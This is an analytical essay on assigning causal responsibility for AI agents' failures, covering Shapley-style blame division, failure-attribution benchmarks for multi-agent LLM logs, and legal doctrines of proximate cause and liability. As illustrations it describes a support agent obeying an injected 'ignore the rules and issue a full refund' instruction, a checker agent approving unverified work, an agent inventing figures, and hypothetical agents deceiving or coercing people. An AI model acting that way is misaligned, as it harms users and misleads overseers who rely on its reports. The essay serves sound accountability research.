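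| Agents that must change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each could improve alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is the but-for test, which assigns the team too much total blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem and blames nobody when two or more had to change. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight, and it can also assign too much total blame. Average participation never assigns too much, but it assigns almost none when all four agents have to change together. This is a serious weakness because agents that fail to coordinate are a likely source of trouble.

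More recent work divides the effect of a single action among the agents who act after it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a case in which a clinician and an AI assistant fail to cure a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery. The method attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between them. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to the logs of teams of language models.

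### Whether an effect has natural shares

All these rules assume there is something to divide. In Halpern's river example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and another dumps 60. If it takes either 50 or 120 kilograms to kill the fish, the Shapley value splits the deaths equally between the companies. If it takes 80, the Shapley value attributes all the deaths to the larger polluter. Dividing by weight gives 62.5% and 37.5% whatever the threshold. Kilograms are a natural unit for the pollution, but there is no such unit for how much each company contributed to the deaths.

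Halpern calls $1/(k+1)$ a "naive" definition and suggests alternatives. One is $1/2^k$, which would lower each voter's degree in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Another counts how many of the possible changes would make an event decisive. If the voters with eight and three votes can split their votes, this second measure gives the smaller voter 3/8 instead of 1/2, because three of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter's votes decisive. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an online essay about charity and careers, argues more broadly that impact is "not a quantity that can be apportioned sensibly to any one individual", though its author later softened some of its conclusions.

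The objection is right that causal facts alone don't fix the shares, but some uses don't require fixed shares. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses degrees of responsibility to guide a search for the obstacles that explain why a self-driving car crashed. A search like this needs only a ranking, and $1/(k+1)$ and $1/2^k$ always rank causes in the same order.

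A penalty does need a number, but the choice between rules for setting it can be explicit and open to argument. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those additions grow. Anyone who dislikes the result has to reject one of these requirements. A court dividing a fixed sum of damages will probably insist that the shares add up. The designer of a penalty has less reason to, since nobody has to collect exactly 100 units, and it matters more that no agent can lower its penalty by behaving worse.

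## Finding the decisive step in the records of AI agents

When AI agents fail at a task, their developer usually wants to find one step to fix, and has less use for shares of responsibility. The developer must work out from a log of the agents' actions which agent's action, at which step, caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. It is a practical test of the theories of causation because researchers can sometimes rerun the agents and see what would have happened if one had acted differently.

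### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that many later papers adopt. Let $\tau$ be a run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

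This is a but-for test that compares the agent's action with a correct action instead of with no action. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Choosing the earliest is a separate rule for picking one cause from several, which Lewis declined to do.

The definition has the same trouble with overdetermination as the test. Suppose one agent gets a company's revenue wrong in a report, another gets the company's name wrong, and the user rejects any report with an error. If only one mistake is corrected, the user still rejects the report, so neither mistake is decisive, although the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts each as part of a cause. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with such cases by choosing the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most.

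The definition must also specify what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means correcting the later mistakes too, so the first mistake in a run would nearly always be decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected action, which makes the definition a but-for test of a single action. The replacement action must still repair a mistake. If any action were allowed, the first agent to speak could have given the right answer, and step 1 would be decisive in almost every run.

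### A checker that misses a mistake

Here is the log of a small team of agents that writes a summary for a user:

1. The planner asks the researcher for a company's revenue.
2. The researcher invents a figure.
3. The writer puts the figure in the summary.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare every figure with its source, approves the summary without doing so.
5. The planner sends the summary to the user, who rejects it.

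If the researcher had looked up the figure, the summary would have been right. If the checker had done its job, it would have sent the summary back, and the researcher would have corrected it. Both mistakes are decisive errors, and the researcher's came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule and give a very similar example, in which a verifier misses a made-up fact. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

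$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

| Step | Would correcting a mistake here have prevented the failure? | Could the run still have succeeded afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner asks | No mistake | Yes |
| 2. Researcher invents | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Writer copies | No mistake | Yes |
| 4. Checker approves | Yes | No |
| 5. Planner sends | No mistake | No |

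Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the researcher's step, which has the first "yes" in the middle column. Chen and colleagues' rule selects the checker's step, which has the first "no" in the last column.

Both mistakes pass the but-for test, so both are causes. The two rules differ only in which one they report, and a developer could reasonably want to know about both. Someone who wants fewer invented figures should fix the researcher, while someone who wants fewer errors of any kind to reach users should fix the checker.

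Chen and colleagues' rule also depends on which agent had the job of checking, not just on what could have happened. A language model can produce almost any text, so the planner might have spotted the invented figure at step 5. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure became inevitable only when the planner sent the summary. The rule selects the checker only if we ignore rescues by agents that didn't have the job of checking. As with the agent watching the boiler, someone has to specify whose job it was. Developers of agent teams can often do this, because they write the agents' instructions.

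A training penalty should cover both the researcher and the checker, not only the agent that one of these rules selects. Under the earliest-error rule alone, the checker would have no reason to check the researcher's figures, and under the inevitability rule alone, the researcher could invent them without penalty as long as a checker came afterwards.

### Rerunning one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests such claims by experiment, treating a run as a structural causal model. At step $k$ the agent sees a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, tools and the conversation so far. It draws an action from its policy, $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, and a tool returns a result $o_k$. At the end, a scoring rule gives the run an outcome $y$ between 0 and 1. An investigator can intervene by forcing an action, replacing a tool's result, editing the conversation or swapping the model.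 The basic intervention only redraws the action from the same policy.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. To test one of these steps, the investigator would:

1. Keep every earlier action as the log records it.
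2. Draw a new action at the chosen step.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the refund goes out.
5. Compare that frequency with the original run, in which it did go out.

The difficulty is that drawing one step again also redraws every later step. Suppose the agent decides to give the refund in 60% of attempts, however it looked up the order, and always carries out its decision. The reruns would then give these results:

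| Step redrawn | Runs with a refund | Shift from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because the agent decides again after each new lookup. Shah therefore selects the *latest* step whose shift is reliably different from zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision, which is the right answer because the step that issued the refund only carried out the decision.

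Shah checked the method on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model, the method found the pivotal step. In another model, where the failure occurred only if two mistakes were made together, Shah used the Shapley value to divide the credit, and the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45. These tests are sensible, but the models are much simpler than the log of a real agent.

The rule for choosing the latest step is flawed because its answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent notices its error while writing the confirmation and reverses the refund in 5% of reruns. Twenty reruns would probably be too few to establish this shift, but a thousand would be enough, and the rule would then select the confirmation. Ignoring small shifts would help, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

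A more serious problem is that the method compares an action with what the same agent usually does. If an agent *always* obeys instructions hidden in messages, redrawing its decision never changes anything, and the method finds no cause. In the summary example, suppose the researcher usually looks figures up. If the checker usually catches invented figures, redrawing step 4 often makes the run succeed, so the rule selects the checker. If the checker never compares anything with its source, redrawing step 4 changes nothing, so the rule selects the researcher, even though this checker is less reliable. An investigator can avoid this problem with Shah's other interventions, such as forcing the checker to make the comparison, but then has to decide what the checker should have done.

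Chen and colleagues limit the effect of later randomness by looking at only the three steps after a correction. A developer can then learn whether the correction improved those steps, but not whether it would have made the task succeed.

### Matching human labels

Most published scores measure agreement with labels, not the effect of a correction. Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They read the logs and didn't rerun the systems. The labelling guidelines also differ from the formal definition, because annotators following them choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, even if another agent made a decisive one earlier.

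The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in only 14.2%. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

*AgenTracer*, by a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trains a small model to find the decisive step. For training data, the team used a language model, given the right answer, to correct each failed run one step at a time, and reran the system after each correction. They labelled the first step whose correction made the run succeed as the decisive error. They also inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

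DCFA needs no training. A language model lists suspicious steps, draws a graph of how they depend on one another, and then estimates how much correcting each candidate would improve the answer. The table shows how often each method found the labelled step in Who&When when it also had the correct answer to the task:

| | Logs of 5–10 steps | Logs of 5–130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
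| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, best of six models | 53.2% | 24.1% |

Despite the improvement, the best result on the longer logs is only 14 correct answers out of 58. Chen and colleagues suggest that missing information is part of the problem, since Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. On their benchmark of 220 failures, adding the agents' inputs and the system's design raised accuracy in finding the decisive step from 17% to 30%. Letting the method rerun steps raised it to 33%.

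DCFA can label the decisive step correctly without running a causal test, as one log of 15 steps shows. A web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming language at step 8. A coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 an assistant made up an answer from them. DCFA selected step 12, on the ground that correcting step 8 or 9 would not have been enough. But it didn't rerun anything. To test step 8, it corrected the log up to that point and left the rest unchanged, so the made-up answer was still there at step 12. With complete definitions, the assistant might have had no reason to make anything up. Holding later steps fixed hides the effects that an early mistake has through them.

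High scores can also come from shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied collections of agent logs in which many failures are omissions. Always naming the last step as decisive, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time, usually because the agent gave up there. On failures where a rerun could verify the decisive step, this rule did about as well as chance.

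Inserted errors create another shortcut. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels from runs in which its makers inserted one error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a classifier reading the reasoning of one step at a time found the error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8% of runs from one of those systems. The classifier had no information about what each step led to, so it must have recognised the errors by how they read.

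### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do without labels. They tested 13 recent models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents refund customers, cancel orders and send emails. The runs averaged 66 steps. A model reads the log of a failed run, then names one step $t$ and a replacement action $a'$. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a placebo. The score is the difference in success rates:

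$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The placebo handles the redrawing of later steps better than Shah's rule, because both sets of continuations contain the same kind of randomness. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. AgenTracer's search had no such placebo, so it could label a step as decisive just because a rerun happened to succeed.

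The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the test was too small to rank the models. Always naming the last step no longer worked well. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it chose the step itself and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so no single correction can fix them.

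A successful repair doesn't show that the repaired step was the only cause, because repairing a different step may also work. In one run of 44 steps, an agent compensated a customer for late deliveries but didn't send the required email correctly. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none with the placebo. Both changes made success more likely. Which step counts as the cause depends on whether one favours earlier or later causes, but a developer who only wants the task done can use either repair.

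All such experiments depend on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment whose tools fail at random, and continued from them with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence used to decide which tools failed. Once this was saved too, every restored run matched the original.

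The mismatches never changed the final grade in this experiment, but they could mislead an investigator studying a single event along the way. Canale and Soulis avoid them by using an environment with no randomness and checking that every recorded result comes out the same. The agent's choices still vary, so they need several continuations.

### Effects that don't end with the log

These methods work best on short runs. An investigator who tests every step of a 66-step run with five reruns each has to execute about 11,000 steps. The number grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 10,000 steps would need about 250 million. Testing only the likely steps takes less computation, but it can miss an early mistake that looked harmless.

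A developer can rerun the simulated shop by resetting it to an earlier state, but no one can reset a customer who has read a real email. Shah therefore excludes tools with real side effects from the method's scope. An investigator could replace the customer with a language model, but the result would then depend on how well the model imitates that customer.

Failure attribution also works backwards from a known failure, while an impact penalty requires working forwards from an action to its effects. An office agent might reschedule a meeting as asked but also send unrequested invitations that lead a partner to miss a funeral. A test of whether the meeting moved would record a success, so nobody would look for a decisive step, and failure attribution wouldn't reveal the harm to the designer however good the method was.

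Even when the failure is known, its causes may lie outside the list of candidates. Under the Who&When guidelines, annotators must choose an agent even if no agent made an obvious mistake. Their label is based on a comparison among the agents, so it can't show that a misleading website or a bad request caused the failure. In Shah's refund example, an investigator could remove the hidden instruction from the message and find that the agent no longer gives the refund. The customer who wrote the instruction would then also be a cause of the refund, although the customer took none of the agent's steps.

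## Proximate cause: how the law limits the reach of causation

In Shah's example, the refund depended on the customer who hid an instruction in a message, the agent that obeyed it, the developer that trained the agent, and whoever founded the shop. No court would make all of them pay. Courts in English-speaking countries therefore ask two questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. The first is whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the harm, which judges usually decide with the but-for test. The second is whether it was also a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to make the defendant liable.

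An American case, *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), shows why the but-for test isn't enough. A tree fell on a speeding railway car. If the driver had kept to the limit, the car would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding passes the test. But speeding doesn't make a falling tree more likely to hit a car, and on another day it might have carried the car past before the tree fell. The court held that the speeding didn't cause the accident. The case resembles the forest fire that grew out of a late email, but its causal chain is much shorter.

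### Directness, foreseeability and risk

Courts have used several tests for the second question. In *Re Polemis* (1921), the English Court of Appeal asked whether the harm was a direct result of the conduct. Workers who were unloading a ship carelessly dropped a plank into the hold. The plank struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned. Nobody could reasonably have expected the plank to strike a spark, but the court held the firm that had hired the ship liable for the whole loss. Under this test, even a long chain of causes is direct unless an event such as a freak coincidence or a stranger's deliberate act breaks it.

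The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected this test in *The Wagon Mound* (1961) and asked instead whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A ship's crew had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf, where hot metal from welding set it alight, and the wharf burned. The ship's operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf. But the trial judge found that the operator couldn't reasonably have known this oil would burn on water, so it wasn't liable for the fire. In 1966, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won their own case, where the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire.

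The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the foreseeability test is often redundant. A court that finds a defendant careless has already decided that the defendant should have foreseen some harm. Asking again is useful only if a different harm occurred, and the court would then do better to ask whether that harm matches the one that made the conduct careless.

The best-known early case behind the third test, proximate cause, is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train dislodged a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. It exploded, and Helen Palsgraf was hurt some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed a duty of care only to people whom its conduct foreseeably endangered. The guard's carelessness posed a foreseeable danger to the package but not to Palsgraf, who was farther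 along the platform. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, now states the idea as a general rule that defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful.

To see how the tests differ, suppose a laboratory robot carelessly drops a small can of nitroglycerine. Dropping it is careless because it might explode. None of the four events in the table would have happened if the robot had held on to the can.

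| What happens next | Direct? | Foreseeable? | Among the risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The can explodes and injures a technician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The can doesn't explode, but it bruises the technician's foot | Yes | Yes | No |
| The can strikes a spark, which lights gas from a leak nobody could have known about | Yes | No | No |
| The technician stays late to report the accident, and lightning strikes her on the way home | No | No | No |

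Unlike the but-for test, all three tests exclude the lightning. However, the last two depend on how we describe the harm. If we describe the risk as "injury from a dropped can" instead of "explosion", it includes the bruised foot. The fire in *Polemis* was unforeseeable as a fire but foreseeable as damage to the ship. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects the parties in AI cases to exploit this, with injured people describing the risk in general terms and developers describing the exact chain of events.

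### Whether the limits are causal

The dissenting judge in *Palsgraf*, William Andrews, thought that courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and fairness. "This is not logic," he wrote. "It is practical politics." Many American legal scholars agreed. On their view, only cause in fact is about causation, and proximate cause is about who should pay.

Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed, arguing in an influential 1959 book that courts follow distinctions people already make when they talk about causes. Of all the conditions necessary for an event, people count only free, informed human actions and abnormal coincidences of natural events as causes, and treat the rest as background. If one of these causes comes between an earlier one and the harm, the earlier one becomes background too. The legal philosopher Michael Moore also argues that causation has real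 limits, but gradual ones, because causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes through more events.

John Gardner, in an article also called *Causation in the Law*, criticises an argument that sceptics often use. They point out that the second question involves a choice about which causes should matter legally, and infer that it isn't a causal question. Gardner replies that the first question involves a choice too, because lawmakers have chosen to hold people responsible for what they cause. A choice to treat two kinds of causal contribution differently doesn't show that the difference between them isn't causal. Gardner is right, but his argument shows only that the limits could be causal.

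Two comparisons suggest that neither side has the whole answer. The first is between the two late emails that each led to a forest fire. One agent was merely slow, while the other had foreseen the fire and wanted it. The common law has a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. It also makes an exception to the rule about coincidences for defendants who use a coincidence as a means. These doctrines hold a human defendant in the second agent's position responsible, but not one in the first's, so the limit can't depend only on the causal chain.

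The second comparison keeps the intention the same and changes the causal chain. A man lights a fuse to blow up a prison wall, knowing that the explosion will kill a guard. In one version the bomb goes off as planned. In the other the fuse goes out, and lightning later relights it. His state of mind and the guard's death are the same in both, but under standard doctrine he legally causes the death only in the first. A test that compares the harm with the risk he took can't explain this difference, because it ignores how the harm came about. Courts seem to care about both the causal chain and the defendant's state of mind, and they use the term "proximate cause" for both.

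### What this means for a value-free rule

If Hart and Honoré or Moore are right that causation has real limits, their views could help a designer who wants a value-neutral impact penalty. A rule could in principle detect those limits without any information about which outcomes are good. But Moore's view requires a measure of how much causation is left after each link, and there is no agreed measure. Hart and Honoré's view requires a list of what counts as abnormal, which raises the same difficulties as Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of normal situations.

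If the sceptics are right, there are no further causal limits to detect, and the designer has to decide what the penalty is for. Economists who study law offer one answer. They think that liability should give people an incentive to prevent harm efficiently, so a "cause" is anything that made the harm more likely. This suits a training penalty better than it suits a court, because the purpose of a penalty is to change behaviour. A foreseeability test of this kind could use the difference

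$$P(H \mid a, K) - P(H \mid \varnothing, K)$$

where $H$ is a kind of harm, $a$ is the agent's action, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $K$ is what the agent knew or should have known when it acted. For the slow agent, the difference is zero, because it had no reason to think that the delay made a fire more likely. For the agent that had worked out the consequences, it is close to 1.

The formula separates the two emails without using intention, which is an advantage. But it is still a but-for comparison, so it also assigns zero to a thief who knows that a second thief is waiting. To avoid that, the designer would have to hold the second thief's inaction fixed, as the Halpern–Pearl definition does. Setting $K$ and $H$ also still requires value judgments, because someone has to decide what the agent should have known and how broadly to describe the harm.

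The third test openly brings in values because it requires a reason for every rule. In the office example, the agent sent unrequested invitations, after which a partner rebooked a flight and missed a funeral. The missed funeral is among the risks behind a rule against such invitations if the company forbids them because they disrupt people's lives, but not if it forbids them to protect confidential plans. A designer who already relies on written rules can record these reasons fairly easily, but one who chose an impact penalty to avoid listing harms would have to list them anyway.

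Legal doctrine also helps with the agent that watched a boiler and didn't use the cut-off. The common law rarely holds people liable for failing to prevent harm, even if the harm depended on their failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three exceptions: people with a special status, people who undertook to help, and people who created the danger. An agent that accepted the job of watching the boiler resembles someone who undertook to help, unlike the other agents that could have reached the cut-off. These exceptions concern duties rather than causal structure, so a designer who insists on a value-free rule can't use them either.

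### When the two factors conflict

Anthropic's constitution already treats the two legal questions as separate considerations, since it lists counterfactual impact and being the proximate cause as different factors.

The two factors can point in opposite directions. Suppose a burglar has an AI agent connected to his phone and wants to enter a house that has an electronic lock. On Monday he asks the agent to examine the lock's software, and it finds and explains a flaw that nobody else knows about. He uses the flaw to break in himself. On Tuesday he wants to enter another house, whose code he has already stolen. He asks the agent to send the code to the lock, which would save him from typing it.

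| | Counterfactual impact | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent explains the flaw | High, since he couldn't have got in otherwise | No, since he opens the door |
| Tuesday: the agent sends the code | Almost none, since he would have typed it | Yes, since the agent opens the door |

An agent that knows what the burglar is doing should refuse both times. Multiplying the two factors would give both actions almost no penalty, because each has one factor close to zero. Using the larger factor would penalize both, but it would also penalize an agent for unlocking an owner's door when the owner could have typed the code, so this approach needs a separate judgment about whether the entry is harmful. Anthropic gives no formula and expects Claude to weigh the factors together.

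Criminal law has a separate category, complicity, for the Monday case. Someone who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty as an accomplice, and Gardner notes that this may include help that made no difference. In his example, a man sells a gun to a killer who could have got another one. A court can hold the seller responsible as an accomplice without deciding that he caused the death in the same sense as the killer.

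Anthropic's hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, depend even more on the agent's role. They restrict Claude's own actions but don't require it to prevent others from causing the same harms, so Claude must never help with a biological attack but has no duty under the constraint to stop one. The constraints mainly cover actions that Claude knows, or thinks quite likely, to be of a forbidden kind. Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a pandemic without breaking any of them. One benefit of this design is that Claude can always satisfy every constraint by refusing. An agent penalized for every harm that depends on its choice may have no such option, since an agent driving on a motorway can't avoid harm by doing nothing.

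### Foreseeing what an autonomous agent will do

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so courts can't hold it liable. They ask instead whether the harm is an effect of what a developer, deployer or user did, with the agent's action as one link in the causal chain. Developers design agents to find solutions that nobody programmed, so they may be able to argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did.

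In Abungu's example, a hospital agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. American courts may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the death. Judges decide the first question, and juries usually decide the other two. In states where judges examine the particular facts when deciding duty, the developer could win before a jury heard the case by arguing that nobody could have predicted this exact error.

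Abungu proposes that, at the duty stage, judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The developer could still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too unexpected. Abungu's reason is that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret. This argument doesn't require an interpretable design that can already do the same work, because the developer also chose to release the agent.

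The proposal would get more cases to a jury, but it might not change how many succeed. Under existing doctrine, a developer can still defeat a claim at the proximate cause stage by arguing that the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, the same argument it would have made to the judge. Abungu thinks juries treat both sides fairly at this stage. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would relax the foreseeability requirement for proximate cause too, so that a developer could be liable for an unexpected harm if it should have anticipated the general risk.

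The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, took a similar position for English law in July 2026. Its legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, isn't binding but will probably influence courts. It concludes that a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). The statement compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm.

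The phrase "of the kind in question" matters because a developer may be unable to predict that its agent will invite a particular partner to a particular meeting. But SABench has already recorded agents sending unauthorised invitations, so the developer can hardly claim that this kind of act was unforeseeable. That defence should become harder to use as researchers publish more such results.

### Proving that an AI system caused the harm

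Even when the harm was foreseeable, a claimant has to prove the first stage, cause in fact. This may be difficult if nobody can establish what an AI system would have done otherwise. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, distinguishes two problems that the UK statement discusses. The evidence is sometimes missing because someone destroyed it or never collected it, and sometimes the system is so opaque that even a complete record wouldn't settle the question.

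If evidence is missing because the defendant breached a duty, English courts can interpret the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A developer that should have recorded an agent's inputs but didn't would be in this position. Experts may also be able to fill the gap by experiment, such as rerunning the agent with one input changed. Such an experiment would face the same difficulties as the reruns in failure attribution.

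For opaque systems, the statement points to two exceptions to the but-for test. The first comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Medical science couldn't determine which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The drafters suggest that a court might reason similarly if an AI's opacity makes the correct counterfactual impossible to establish. A company could then be liable because its system made a harm more likely, even if the system had no part in causing it.

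The second exception, material contribution to damage, applies when several parties who each breached a duty contributed to one harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Suppose a thousand companies each carelessly let an agent send a request to the same server, and 600 requests are enough to crash it. No company passes the but-for test, but a court could hold each one liable for materially contributing. According to the statement, nothing in principle prevents courts from applying this exception to AI.

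APIL, a British association of injury lawyers, was less confident in its response to the draft statement. It warned that courts might not extend their exceptions to AI, and that this uncertainty would make it hard for injured people to find a lawyer willing to take their case. This is a serious worry because people who can't afford to bring a case won't benefit from a rule that a court might have adopted.

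The European Union has instead written presumptions into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants don't have to show that the company was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but a court must presume the causal link in two situations:

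- The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely.

A court must also presume a *defect* if, for instance, the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it, or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The second condition is close to the test in the Third Restatement, but it helps the claimant instead of limiting liability.

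Suppose an AI system controls a home boiler and lacks a cut-off that safety law requires. The boiler overheats and burns down the house. Because the cut-off is missing, the court presumes that the system is defective, and because fires typically follow from such a defect, it also presumes that the defect caused this one. The company can rebut the presumption of causation, for example by showing that an electrical fault in the kitchen started the fire. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a business that lost a customer because of an agent's stray email.

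These presumptions determine who loses when nobody can establish what happened, without changing what causation is. The designer of a training penalty needs a rule for such cases too, because an agent penalised only for effects that appear in a log has a reason to leave steps out of it. The designer could presume that any step the agent should have recorded, but didn't, caused the harm that followed. As in the English cases, the presumption should apply only to gaps the agent itself created, or it would penalise agents for other people's poor record-keeping.

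## Human decisions between the agent and the effect

When a burglar uses a flaw an AI agent explained to him, his decision comes between the agent's act and the break-in. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and a superseding cause if it ends the earlier actor's responsibility. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a later human act ends that responsibility if it is "free deliberate and informed" and the person means to exploit the situation the earlier actor created.

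*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) discusses an example from Hart and Honoré's book. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are dying, a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Under the rule that a later voluntary act breaks the causal chain, the second person caused the forest fire and the first did not. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, the first person would have caused it. The fire depends on the cigarette in both cases, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish them.

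Hart and Honoré applied the rule even when the later act was natural and probable, so it differs greatly from a test of foreseeability. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for starting forest fires and can predict with 99% confidence that this user will follow them. The rule still excuses the chatbot if the user chooses freely. That result is hard to accept when the system may become very good at predicting people.

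The rule has exceptions. An act isn't informed if someone has deceived the person who does it. If an agent falsely tells a camper that rangers want him to burn a patch of scrub, and the forest catches fire, the fire is the agent's effect. An act isn't free if someone coerces it, so the fire is also the agent's effect if the agent threatens to publish the camper's private messages unless he lights it. Provocation is harder to classify. A camper who lights a fire in a rage at an agent's insults still chooses to do it, but without calm deliberation. English criminal law traditionally treated provocation as a partial excuse that reduced murder to manslaughter, and it seems right to treat this fire as partly the agent's effect.

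Sometimes the earlier actor has a duty to guard against the later act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to get wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing. The Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable, because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against. An agent whose job is to lock an office at night would be in the decorator's position.

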